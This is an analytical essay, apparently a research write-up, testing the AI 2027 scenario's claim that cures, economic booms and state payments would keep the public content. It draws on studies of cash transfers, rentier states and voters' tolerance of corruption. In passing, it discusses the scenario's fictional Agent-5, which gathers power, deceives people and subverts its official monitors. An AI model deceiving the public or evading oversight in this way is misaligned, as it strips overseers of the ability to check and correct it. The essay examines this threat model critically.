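Cures might satisfy people for longer than money does. Easterlin thought people were less likely to compare themselves with others, or to get used to what they had, in health and family life than in income. Curing a woman's arthritis helps her just as much if her neighbour's arthritis is cured too. If Easterlin was right, the new medicines arriving each week in 2028 could improve the public mood more than economic growth does.

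There is little direct evidence on whether new medicines earn political goodwill. The closest case may be the American programme that paid for HIV treatment abroad, mostly in Africa. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood, 2014) found that the programme substantially improved opinions of the United States in the countries that received the aid. Because America might have given more to countries that already liked it, the study used the severity of each country's epidemic to isolate the effect of the aid. The programme resembles Agent-5's medicines in one respect, since a powerful outsider supplied drugs that kept people alive.

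The drug industry's reputation suggests that new cures don't make people content. When Gallup asked Americans about 25 industries in 2019, pharmaceuticals came last, with 27% viewing the industry positively and 58% negatively. That is a net rating of −31, close to OpenBrain's −35 in July 2027. Americans objected to drug prices and to the industry's part in the opioid crisis, and its existing medicines didn't make up for that. Agent-5 might avoid the problem by making its medicines cheap, though AI 2027 doesn't mention what they cost.

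Most people are also not seriously ill at any given time, so a new cancer drug makes a big difference to patients and their families but is just good news to everyone else. Weekly announcements of new cures might still add to a general sense that things are going well, which is the other part of contentment. Nobody seems to have measured how large that effect is or how long it lasts.

### Americans and the AI boom of 2025 and 2026

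The United States has had its own AI boom, but the public hasn't warmed to the technology. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In October 2026, the same month the Nasdaq share index reached a record, the AP-NORC polling centre titled its latest results *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

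On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on whether to restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI. CNBC counted 41 such local ballot measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

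Those votes don't necessarily show opposition to AI, since a person could object to a huge building and a higher electricity bill without objecting to AI. Free Systems notes an argument that opposition to data centres has more to do with dislike of local development than with AI. Although many Americans were hostile to AI in 2026, Free Systems also points out that it was a low priority for most Americans that spring. When Fox News asked people to name the country's most important issue, at most 1% could have answered AI, compared with the 20% who do so in the scenario's October 2027.

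A good reply in defence of premise 3 is that most people have not yet gained much from AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market brought the total to about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The economy normally grows by more than 0.6% in a few months, and people with few shares would hardly have noticed their part of the gain.

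The American record shows that a booming stock market and enormous investment are not enough to make AI popular, which agrees with the scenario's account of most of 2027. It doesn't test whether large, widely shared gains make people content, because there haven't been any.

### Plenty and upheaval in Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of July 2026, people become far richer and find this unsettling. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent AI research from accelerating out of control and to open the training of advanced AI to inspection. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development when AIs are about as good as the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

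Even under this slowdown, growth reaches 50% in 2032, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, which adds that critics dispute the plan's assumptions about how quickly AI would spread and how much automated research would achieve. Governments later limit growth to about one doubling a year, fearing that anything faster would be destabilising. According to a footnote to the scenario, which a reader quoted under the announcement, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold over the 2030s. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year according to Astral Codex Ten.

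Kokotajlo described what this would be like in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In his description, people's material needs are more than met, and robots build a nice new home for anyone who wants one. But he expects the existing political factions to be destroyed and rebuilt, and many ideologies to be replaced by new ones, some based on ideas from AIs. When the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether people would experience this positively, he answered, "Oh, no. I think it's going to be very bewildering and scary." He thought people would be happy about the abundance, but was much less sure they would be happy about the social changes.

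That is far from "happy to be replaced". The people in Plan A have a large income, AIs whose training is open to public inspection, and more time to adjust than people in the race ending. On material grounds alone, they should be at least as content as the race ending's Americans in mid-2028, who have had about six months of Agent-5's economy and an unspecified amount of government generosity.

This could be because a superintelligence manages the transition in mid-2028 in AI 2027, while Plan A has no superintelligence until 2040. AI 2027 credits the superintelligence's skill for people's happiness at losing their jobs in both the race and slowdown endings. In Plan A, people have to cope with the upheaval with the help of AIs no better than top human experts. If so, much of the contentment in the race ending comes from how well Agent-5 handles people, and the same wealth under a less capable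 manager would leave them much more anxious.

Kokotajlo may also have changed his mind, or he may have thought harder about ordinary life in Plan A than he and his co-authors did about ordinary life in the race ending, which covers it in only a few sentences. He had already predicted protests in his interview with Douthat.

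## Whether income from the state buys political quiet

When Kokotajlo told Douthat that governments would buy protesters off with handouts, he assumed that money from the state makes angry people quieter. People might be grateful to a government that pays them, and come to like it and vote for it. The money might also quiet them without gratitude, because people who pay no taxes may take little interest in how the state spends money that didn't come from them.

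Researchers have tested whether income from the state makes people grateful to the government and whether it makes them stop watching it, though with far smaller sums than the "incredibly luxurious" income of 2029. Grateful people could still turn against Agent-5 if they learned what it was planning, but people who had stopped watching the government would be less likely to find out.

### Gratitude in Uruguay

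The clearest case of gratitude comes from Uruguay. In March 2005, after a severe economic crisis, a left-wing coalition took office and started a temporary programme, PANES, for the country's poorest households. It paid them about $70 a month, more than half of what the average applicant household had reported earning, and gave most of them a debit card for food. Nearly one in ten Uruguayan households took part.

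In *Government Transfers and Political Support*, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2009) studied how the payments affected people's opinion of the government. Officials accepted households whose predicted income fell below a cut-off. Families just below the cut-off were almost exactly as poor as families just above it. They could not have tailored their answers to qualify, because researchers wrote the formula for predicting income only after the interviews that supplied the data. Which of these families got the money was therefore close to random.

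About eighteen months into the programme, interviewers asked 1,942 households near the cut-off whether the government was better than, worse than or the same as the previous one. Support for the government was around 91% among families who qualified and 77% among those who narrowly missed out. The payments raised support by 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the method of calculation, or by 11 to 13 in the version published in 2011. They mostly won over people who would otherwise have seen no difference between the two governments, and few opponents.

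PANES ended in December 2007. Two or three months later, its former recipients were still 8 to 12 points more favourable to the government than families on the other side of the old cut-off, although both groups were by then equally likely to be getting cash from the replacement programme. However, some former recipients still had food cards that the other families were waiting for.

Manacorda and colleagues suggest that voters know little about politicians and use a payment to learn whom those politicians care about. They can't rule out simple reciprocity, and both explanations may be true. If voters are learning, income support could reassure people about Agent-5 more than growth does. The leaked memo had raised doubts about intentions, and money for people who have lost their jobs looks like evidence of good ones. Growth is evidence of competence, which nobody doubted. But the payments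 would be as weak a form of evidence as the boom, since a hostile AI could pay people too.

The Uruguayan study measured opinions rather than votes. Uruguay held no national election while the programme ran, and the ministry feared that asking people how they planned to vote would look inappropriate. People can also prefer the current government to the last one and still want its accounts audited.

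### Mexico's disputed bonus

Researchers disagree about how a cash programme affected voting in Mexico's 2000 presidential election. From 1997 the programme, called Progresa, gave poor rural families an average of $35 a month, about a quarter of their income, if the children went to school and the family attended medical check-ups. To evaluate it, officials randomly chose 320 villages to start in September 1998 and made another 186 wait until January 2000. By the election in July 2000, the early villages had been in the programme for 21 months and the late ones for six.

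De La O (2013), in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, compared the two groups. Turnout was about 5 percentage points higher in precincts with an early village, and the share of adults who voted for the governing party, the PRI, was 3.7 points higher. The opposition parties did equally well in both groups. De La O concluded that the money had brought PRI supporters to the polls without converting anyone. The PRI still lost the presidency, by about six points, after some 70 years in power.

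Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, reanalysed the experiment and found no bonus. Mexico publishes election results by precinct, not by village, so De La O had matched villages to precincts by name. One precinct's villages had a total of 97 inhabitants in 1995, but the matching had wrongly added a town of more than 100,000 people. In a 2018 appendix, Imai and colleagues reported that 71.3% of the precincts had the wrong population. When they matched villages to precincts by geographic coordinates instead, they found that Progresa had no statistically significant effect on turnout or on votes for the PRI.

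Imai and colleagues also ran their own experiment on public health insurance in Mexico, which is a closer parallel to Agent-5's medicines than cash is. The insurance had no effect on support for the governing party in the 2006 election either. That election came less than a year after the experiment began, perhaps too soon for many people to have been ill enough to notice the benefit.

Both Mexican programmes followed fixed rules that gave politicians no say in who benefited. Many studies have found that voters do reward politicians for money they hand out as they choose. A basic income that everyone receives by law leaves politicians even less discretion than Progresa did. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, both parties promise one, so a voter who is pleased with it has no reason to thank one party more than the other.

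But these experiments compare people who got money with people who didn't, or who got it later. If Progresa had improved everyone's opinion of the government equally, including that of villagers who expected their own turn soon, the researchers would have found no difference between the groups. A universal income could improve a whole country's opinion of its government in this way, and no comparison between neighbours would detect it.

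### Uganda's grants and the opposition

In Uganda, money from the government seems to have helped the opposition. In 2008 the government invited groups of young people to submit plans for small businesses, and it randomly chose 265 of the 535 eligible groups to receive grants of nearly $400 per person. Four years later, the grants had raised employment by 17% and earnings by 38%.

*Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2018) found that grant recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party, and that they campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition. Some may have credited the wrong people for the grants, and some may have picked up new political views from their groups.

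Another possible explanation is that the money made them independent of the ruling party. A poor person who relies on the party for favours has a reason to support it in public, but she doesn't need to once she has a decent income of her own. The 2017 working paper emphasised this explanation more than the published article did, and described the move towards the opposition in stronger terms.

Unlike a basic income, the Ugandan grants could leave people with earnings that did not depend on further payments. A tailor who had spent her grant on a sewing machine kept earning from it whatever she said about the president. If that independence made the Ugandans bolder, the displaced accountant of 2028 could be more cautious, because she needs a new payment every month. She might also feel quite safe, though, if the law guaranteed the income to everyone.

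### A thousand dollars a month in the United States

No government paid for the largest American trial, so gratitude to a government can't explain its results. OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, organised the study, which ran from 2020 to 2023 according to The 19th (2024). Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* presents the study as a rare chance to see whether income itself changes people's politics.

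Broockman, Vivalt and colleagues, in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found no effect of the money on political participation or engagement, and people's political preferences largely stayed the same. Many political scientists would have expected the money to make people more active, since richer Americans vote more than poorer ones. The trial was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that difference.

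Some recipients also had more free time. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients' participation in the labour market fell by 4.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The extra money and time lasted longer than the contented period in the race ending, but recipients did not become much more or less politically active.

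This is some evidence against the claim that comfortable people stop pressing for answers. But $12,000 a year is not luxury. Most recipients still had bills to worry about, and they lived among people whose circumstances had not changed. A payment that ended everyone's money worries at once might have effects that a trial with 1,000 scattered recipients can't reproduce.

### The fear of losing a payment

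The size of the payment seems to make some difference. In *Electoral reciprocity in programmatic redistribution*, Galiani, Hajj and colleagues (2016) analysed two experiments with cash payments in Honduras. Small payments before the 2001 presidential election had no effect on turnout or the governing party's vote, but larger ones before the 2013 election did. A later paper, *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, cites a review of many such studies, which found generally positive effects on support for incumbents. There is therefore some evidence for gratitude, but it is mixed.

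Losing a payment might also affect votes more than getting one does. Happiness falls more in a recession than it rises in an equally large expansion. If voters reacted to payments the same way, an official in 2028 could expect little thanks for sending cheques and a lot of anger for interrupting them.

That would make it riskier to question Agent-5, because a pause would threaten the tax revenue that funds everyone's payments. Even people who felt no warmth towards Agent-5 might vote against whoever ordered the pause. Income support could therefore protect Agent-5 even if the public were frightened. But it can't explain why officials failed to act in December 2027, because AI 2027 doesn't mention generous treatment of displaced workers until 2028.

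### States that do not need their citizens' taxes

A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens. In his 2001 paper *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether this makes a state less democratic. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the more a country relied on exporting oil, the less democratic it tended to be.

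Ross described several mechanisms that could produce this. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax ask fewer questions about how the government spends. It can provide jobs and subsidies, which ease the pressure for political change. It can also use the money to prevent the formation of independent groups that could organise discontented people. Ross called these three mechanisms the rentier effect. He added that oil money can pay for police and soldiers, and that a country that relies on oil may never develop the educated, specialised workforce that has pushed for democracy elsewhere.

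Only the jobs and subsidies work by pleasing people, so a country with low taxes, no trade unions and a large secret police can be quiet even if its people are miserable.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the theory in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out, in effect, that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark is a poor way to judge what Saudi Arabia would have been like without oil, so they followed countries through their own histories, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. Growing reliance on oil and minerals was not associated with a turn towards dictatorship, and some of their estimates suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to obstruct democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of it from foreign companies and kept most of the profits.

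Even if Ross is right, most of his evidence concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. The United States of 2027 has more in common with Norway than with Saudi Arabia. But the American government of late 2029, unlike Norway's, does not have to tax workers heavily or persuade people to work.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, apply the rentier theory to AI and give a formula, from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, for how much a state can raise by taxing work. As a share of GDP, the most it can raise is

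(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, which includes AI, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. Suppose *ε* is 0.5, for illustration. If capital gets 40% of income, roughly its current share in the United States, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP. If capital gets 90%, the ceiling falls to less than 10%, and a state that wants to spend more has to find the rest elsewhere, presumably mostly from AI.

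Irwin and colleagues expect such a state to lose interest in its citizens' needs, and say that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have long provided citizens with public jobs and free health care. The mistake matters because the Gulf states are the better parallel to the race ending, in which Americans are rich and well looked after but have less and less say. Even in the Gulf, state money hasn't always bought quiet. In 2011, Kuwaitis forced out their prime minister soon after receiving a large cash grant.

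### Taxpayers and windfalls in experiments

Comparisons between countries can't easily show whether paying taxes makes people watch their government. Several researchers have therefore tested it directly.

Laura Paler ran a public awareness campaign with 1,863 people in one Indonesian district and published the results in 2013. The campaign encouraged some people to think of the local government's money as their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall from outside. The first group was more willing to monitor the government and to act against incumbents.

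Jonathan Weigel studied real taxes in the Congolese city of Kananga. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods for a property tax that hardly anyone had paid before. Payment in those neighbourhoods rose by about 11 percentage points, and residents became about 5 points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or fill in a form assessing its performance. This is good evidence for the theory because attending a meeting takes much more time than telling an interviewer that one cares about corruption.

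Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues got a different result in six experiments in Ghana and Uganda, published in 2021. They compared people's reactions to the misuse of taxes, oil revenue and foreign aid, and found little consistent difference. In related work they argued that people demand accountability for money they feel they own, and that many Ghanaians and Ugandans feel they own the oil revenue and the aid as well.

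A feeling of ownership could reconcile these findings. A visit from a tax collector makes it obvious to people that the government is spending their money, and they may see oil under their own soil as theirs without any reminder. If so, whether Americans monitored the revenue from Agent-5 would depend on whether they saw it as their own wealth or as a gift from the AI. None of these experiments took place in a rich country, and even the longest was short compared with a generation of living on oil revenue.

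### Leverage and contentment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the rentier argument from the state's budget to society as a whole. It argues that economies and governments serve human needs as well as they do largely because they can't run without people. People influence them both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because firms need workers and customers and states need taxpayers. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI takes over the work, the need for people disappears, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

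This can happen without any AI scheming against anyone, which is a large difference from AI 2027. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. In one version, people stay rich, perhaps because of a basic income, and their apparent prosperity hides their shrinking share of economic power. In a worse version, people struggle to live because AIs outbid them for land and energy. The race ending moves from the first version to something like the second in early 2030, when Consensus-1 seeks the land people live on.

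Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series whose title alludes to the "resource curse" of oil states. They expect companies and governments that earn their income from AI to stop investing in people, because people will no longer bring in much income. Their remedies include spreading AI's abilities widely, so that ordinary people stay economically useful, and strengthening democratic institutions before the incentives change.

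Neither work's argument depends on people being happy. A contented worker has leverage but sees no reason to use it. A person whom the economy no longer needs may be furious, but she has no job to strike from and no taxes to withhold. If newspapers proved that Agent-5 was lying, the contented worker would get angry and officials would have to worry about her, while the anger of the person without a job would make much less difference to them.

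In a democracy, a person living on income from the state would still have a vote, and it would count as much as a taxpayer's. Many retired Americans do no paid work and live largely on money from the state, yet they vote more reliably than the young, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argued that Social Security itself helped make them so active, because it gave them the means to take part and a benefit to defend.

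Pensioners are better evidence that income from the state affects which issues people speak up about than that it makes them quiet. A public that turned out in huge numbers to protect its basic income might still never ask about Agent-5's goals.

The loss of leverage also comes too late to explain the officials' silence. In December 2027, when humans could probably still have regained control, nearly all Americans have jobs and the government still needs their taxes. By 2029 Americans have lost most of this leverage, and AI 2027 attributes the lack of resistance at that point to captured institutions as well as comfort.

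### The AI dividends of 2026

American politicians and executives are already proposing payments from AI's profits. In June 2026 the writer Kyle Saunders collected the main plans in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*. He compared them with *Betting on Humans* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which rejects a basic income and public ownership stakes and favors helping young people into work.

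| Who | Where the money would come from | What people would get |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | "Pieces" of the companies |
| Bernie Sanders | A one-time tax on the stock of the biggest AI firms | A public wealth fund |
| Elizabeth Warren | A tax on data centres' electricity and a wealth tax on AI billionaires | Money for displaced workers |
| OpenAI | Contributions from AI companies, among other sources | A national fund that owns part of the AI economy |
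| Elon Musk | Not specified | Government cheques, as a "universal high income" |
| Leicht and Ball | A higher corporate income tax | Subsidised jobs for junior workers |

Supporters describe the plans as sharing. Trump called his idea a "partnership with the American people", and Altman wants every American to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". Saunders thinks the real motive is "elite self-preservation". His best evidence is that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, urged other billionaires to support a good tax on AI now, because otherwise they would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob".

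Amodei called this a "pragmatic argument", and he was addressing people with a lot of money to lose, so he may have chosen the reason most likely to persuade them, even if it was not his own. Sanders and Warren want to tax the companies and their owners with or without their agreement, so the owners' self-preservation does not easily explain the two senators' plans. A payment can also be fair and still calm people down. Someone who loses her career to an AI might have a just claim on part of its profits even if the company is glad she stops protesting.

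Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who wrote the Free Systems essay on jobless prosperity, doubts that AI companies' offers would calm anyone for long. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds and taxes on computing power. Hall thinks that lasting social contracts in America have come from conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while workers were occupying factories and the populist Huey Long was demanding something more radical. An offer from the companies that caused the disruption is more like a proposal to settle out of court, and the public can take the money and ask for more. Hall expects it to ask for bans on AI in some industries, a worker veto over automation and much higher taxes.

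Saunders raises a good objection to this. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck gave workers state insurance to weaken the socialists, and the system lasted for a century even though nobody had forced him to create it. Saunders replies that Bismarck didn't own the factories that had to pay, whereas the AI companies are designing a scheme that is supposed to bind the companies themselves.

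Bismarck also failed to defeat the Social Democrats with his insurance. German workers accepted it and kept voting for the party, which won more votes than any other in 1890 and was the largest in parliament by 1912.

Even a payment that satisfied only some people could weaken the pressure for scrutiny. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest in *Automation and Its Discontents* that anger about automation could help create enough political pressure for a ban on risky AI. In the scenario's October 2027, people who fear for their jobs and people who fear misalignment are on the same side. A generous dividend might satisfy the first group and leave the second too small to worry Congress.

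The form of the payment could matter as much as its size. A monthly cheque gives people something to lose but no right to see the accounts. A real ownership share might make them feel the money is theirs, and if de la Cuesta and colleagues are right, they would then watch it more closely. But shareholders tend to dislike anything that interrupts profits, and 300 million small shareholders might be very reluctant to have Agent-5 switched off for three months. The citizen's dividend in Plan A would have the same drawback, though people there can inspect how the AIs are trained.

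Free Systems proposes that the companies focus on supplying information. Hall wants them to publish data on how people use AI and which jobs it displaces, and to promise in advance to share profits if unemployment due to AI passes a set level. In the longer run, he imagines an automated system that constantly checks what happens inside the leading companies and reports it to the public. Such a system would have to work even on an AI that resisted being checked, and in the race ending Agent-5 has subverted its official monitors by mid-2028.

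## Whether voters forgive known wrongdoing in good times

If monitoring of that kind worked, Americans in 2028 might learn that Agent-5 had done something wrong. Officials would then have to guess whether voters would hold it against them during a boom. The closest evidence comes from research on how voters react to dishonest politicians, and many political scientists suspect that voters are more forgiving when the economy is good.

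The suspicion that voters forgive known wrongdoing in good times begins with economic voting, which means rewarding or punishing those in office for the state of the economy. *Corruption performance voting and the electoral context* (Ecker, Glinitzer and Meyer, 2015) describes a voter who looks back over the government's term. If she is satisfied, she votes to keep it, and if she isn't, she gives the opposition a chance, whatever she thinks of its plans. The economy matters so much to this judgement because nearly everyone wants growth and jobs, and even people who ignore politics notice when work is hard to find.

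Ecker and colleagues examined 20 elections in Western and Central Eastern Europe and found that people who perceived a lot of corruption tended to vote against the governing parties, especially if they thought a change of government would make a difference. In the race ending, politicians who do without Agent-5 lose out to their rivals, so a voter who distrusted Agent-5 might doubt that another party would help.

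### He steals but he delivers

In 1977 the political scientists Rundquist, Strom and Peters argued that a voter might knowingly support a corrupt candidate who agreed with her on issues she cared about. Later researchers extended the argument to corrupt candidates whom voters consider competent. Latin Americans have a saying for this, *roba pero hace*, "he steals but he delivers".

*Roba Pero Hace?* (Esaiasson and Muñoz, 2014) opens with the mayor of La Vall d'Alba, a Spanish town of 3,000 people, who faced allegations of corruption in 2007. Neighbours had given him 13 properties while he was in office, and he had sold some for a large sum after their zoning changed from farmland to building land. Over the same years he had attracted enough investment for projects including a high school, a medical centre, an indoor swimming pool and a bullfighting arena. At the next election he and his party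 won 71% of the vote, their best result ever.

The town's voters may have forgiven him because of the swimming pool, disbelieved the allegations, or disliked the other candidates more. A single election can't separate these explanations, so researchers have turned to large surveys and experiments.

### Presidents in good times and bad

Zechmeister and Zizumbo-Colunga (2010), in *El costo político de la corrupción*, reported that Latin Americans see a lot of corruption and that those who see more of it generally think less of their president. In a 2013 article using surveys from 19 countries with presidential systems, they found that the size of this penalty depends on the economy. People who thought the national economy was doing badly marked their president down more for corruption than people who thought it was doing well, and the same was true of people in struggling regions. The article's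 summary in Zizumbo-Colunga's *Publications and Working Papers* says that incumbents "can escape the court of public opinion when the economy is performing well".

Voters' own finances made less difference than the national or regional economy. If that is true of Americans too, good economic news could protect officials in December 2027, when most people have seen the growth figures but received few of the benefits.

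When people are asked how much corruption they see, their answers may result from their approval of the president rather than cause it. A voter who likes him because of the boom may decide for that reason that he must be honest. Rosas and Manzetti (2015), in *Reassessing the Trade-off Hypothesis*, tried to avoid this problem by asking whether people had experienced corruption themselves. They used 83 surveys of more than 141,000 people in 18 Latin American countries between 2004 and 2012.

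Victims of corruption rated their presidents poorly even when growth was strong, prices were stable and jobs were plentiful. This counts against the idea that prosperity cancels the penalty. But the penalty was larger when inflation and unemployment were high, so prosperity may still reduce it. Slow growth did not increase the penalty. Rosas and Manzetti had expected this, because inflation hurts everyone while growth may reach only some people. Much of Latin America's growth also came from commodity exports, for which voters had little reason to credit the president.

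These results count against the claim that Agent-5's boom protected anyone. The race ending's most dramatic economic figure is its growth rate, but growth didn't matter in Latin America. Jobs would matter more, and in mid-2028 people are losing them. Voters might be forgiving if displaced workers quickly find jobs in the special economic zones. Otherwise, voters could be as severe as they would be in a slump, even with the economy growing at 80% a year.

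The comparison isn't perfect, because the people in Rosas and Manzetti's study had experienced corruption firsthand. An American who reads about Agent-5's misconduct in the newspaper may feel less strongly about it than a Peruvian who has had to bribe a clerk.

Carlin, Love and Martínez-Gallardo, whom Rosas and Manzetti cite, point out that approval ratings are a way to hold presidents to account between elections. Presidents in Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador who ignored public anger resigned after riots. American officials in late 2027 are almost a year from the next election, so any pressure on them would have to come through approval ratings, protests or Congress.

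### How plainly the offence is described

Experiments let researchers change the economy or the politician's record while keeping everything else the same. The results conflict, even within one country.

In survey experiments published in 2013, Marko Klašnja and Joshua Tucker compared Sweden, which has little corruption, with Moldova, which has a lot. As Esaiasson and Muñoz summarise the results, Swedes punished corrupt politicians whatever the state of the economy, but Moldovans did not punish incumbents for taking bribes when the economy was good. One possible reason is that a Swede who rejects a corrupt politician can easily find an honest one, while a Moldovan may expect the replacement to take bribes too.

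Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro and Matthew Winters described to Brazilians a mayor who often took bribes when awarding contracts but had completed many public works. In their 2013 article they found little evidence that people would accept the bribes in return for the works, even though corruption is common in Brazil, as it is in Moldova. Only the wealthiest participants were somewhat willing to tolerate them.

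Esaiasson and Muñoz suspected that people were reacting largely to the word "bribery". In their own experiment, in Spain and Sweden, the mayor was accused of favouring local developers with close links to his party, with no mention of an illegal act or personal gain. They told some people that he had greatly improved public services and the town's prospects, and told others that he had governed badly. They also left out the accusations for some people in each group, which made four versions of the story.

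This time people in both countries forgave, preferring a competent mayor facing the accusations to an honest but less competent one. Swedes had not done this in Klašnja and Tucker's experiment. The difference between the Swedish results is probably partly due to the wording, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

People also judged the same accusation to be less serious when the mayor was competent. Esaiasson and Muñoz explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that conflict. Someone who believes that the mayor fixed the schools and that he is corrupt can remove the discomfort by deciding that he did nothing very bad. If they are right, a good record makes the offence look less serious to voters, as well as making them more willing to overlook it.

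The warning that Agent-5 is gathering power is vague, like the accusation of favouring friendly developers, and a public that loves its new apps might dismiss it. The leaked memo about Agent-4 made a specific accusation, more like the Brazilian description, and it caused fury despite the boom.

### When the crime brings jobs

In most of these studies, the politician's good record is separate from his corruption. Agent-5's benefits and danger are harder to separate, because removing Agent-5 would end both. The closest parallel is corruption that itself benefits the public.

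Klašnja, Lupu and Tucker, in *When Do Voters Sanction Corrupt Politicians?*, surveyed just over 1,500 people in each of Argentina, Chile and Uruguay in 2017. Each person read about two invented candidates for mayor, an incumbent and a challenger, and chose one. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' gender, party and record on bribery, the source of the information about bribery, and whether the economy had improved under the incumbent. Some also read that corruption was common in the province, or that a corrupt candidate's dealings had brought construction jobs to the town.

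Candidates with a reputation for fighting bribery won about 53% support, and corrupt ones won about 18%. An accusation of corruption with no excuse attached lowered a candidate's support by 36 percentage points. If the corruption had created jobs, support fell by 27 points, so voters reduced the penalty by about a quarter.

The poorer and less educated respondents, who were more likely to want construction work, forgave about five or six points more than the others. There was also statistically weak evidence that unemployed people were more forgiving, and that people in general were more forgiving when the economy had got worse. A job is worth most to someone who needs one, so this suggests that prosperity could make voters harder to win over. A family living on the luxurious income of 2029 might not forgive much for a little more money.

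In the Brazilian study, by contrast, the wealthiest participants were more tolerant. It is hard to say from these two studies whether rich or poor people forgive more easily.

Klašnja and colleagues also found that telling people corruption was widespread did not reduce the penalty. This casts some doubt on the idea that Moldovans forgave corruption because they expected it of every politician. It also suggests that officials who relied on Agent-5 could not count on voters to excuse them because everyone else relied on it too.

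Other studies also find that voters punish corrupt politicians less when they benefit. Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do People Forgive Corrupt Politicians?* (2021) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 people in Catalonia, in which a good record in office raised the stated chance of voting for a corrupt mayor by 14 percentage points. In a Greek experiment that Esaiasson and Muñoz cite, cutting council taxes gained a corrupt mayor eight points. They also cite research on real local elections in Spain. Mayors whose corruption had increased economic activity, for example by allowing more building, lost no votes over it, while those whose corruption had plainly made the town worse off lost heavily.

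### A laboratory game in Bogotá

Andrés Barinas-Forero and Carlos Scartascini, two researchers at the Inter-American Development Bank, tested the effect of good times on politicians as well as voters. They had university students in Bogotá play a game for real money. Barinas-Forero and Scartascini (2024) set out the rules in *Corruption and Political Accountability under Economic Shocks*, a preliminary paper with 541 students. Barinas-Forero and Scartascini (2025) gave the final results, from 800 students, in *Why Do Politicians Get Away with Corruption in Good Economic Times?*

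Each round paired a "citizen" with a "politician" whom she would not meet again. The citizen started with 100 points and paid 40 of them in tax. The politician, who had a salary of 120 points, could spend all 40 on public goods or spend 20 and pocket the other 20. A computer playing the national government then randomly added either 20 points or nothing to the spending. Each unit of public goods earned the citizen 30 points.

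In bad times a unit cost 20 points to produce, and in good times it cost 10. Both players knew which it was, but the citizen saw only how many units she received, not who had paid for them.

| Politician's choice | Computer adds | Units in bad times | Units in good times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets half | Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| Pockets half | 20 points | 2 | 4 |
| Spends everything | Nothing | 2 | 4 |
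| Spends everything | 20 points | 3 | 6 |

The citizen could then pay 30 points to cut the politician's salary to 80. She got no money back, so a purely selfish citizen would never have paid.

Politicians pocketed the money 59% of the time in good times and 51% in bad times. Citizens punished them at almost the same rate in both, 15.4% and 16%. Punishment depended on how many units citizens received. They punished 36% of the time when they received the lowest possible number, which proved that the politician had taken the money. The rate was about 10% for the middle number, which did not settle whether the politician had, and 3% to 6% for the highest.

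So good times made politicians worse without making citizens more lenient. The punishment rates support this, but two summaries of the study partly contradict it. *When the Economy Booms, So Do Corruption and Impunity*, a 2025 IDB article about the study, reports that citizens became less willing to punish. The abstract of the full paper, *Corruption and Political Accountability in Good and Bad Economic Times* (2025), says that citizens' willingness to punish was stable, but a few sentences later says that they were more forgiving in good times.

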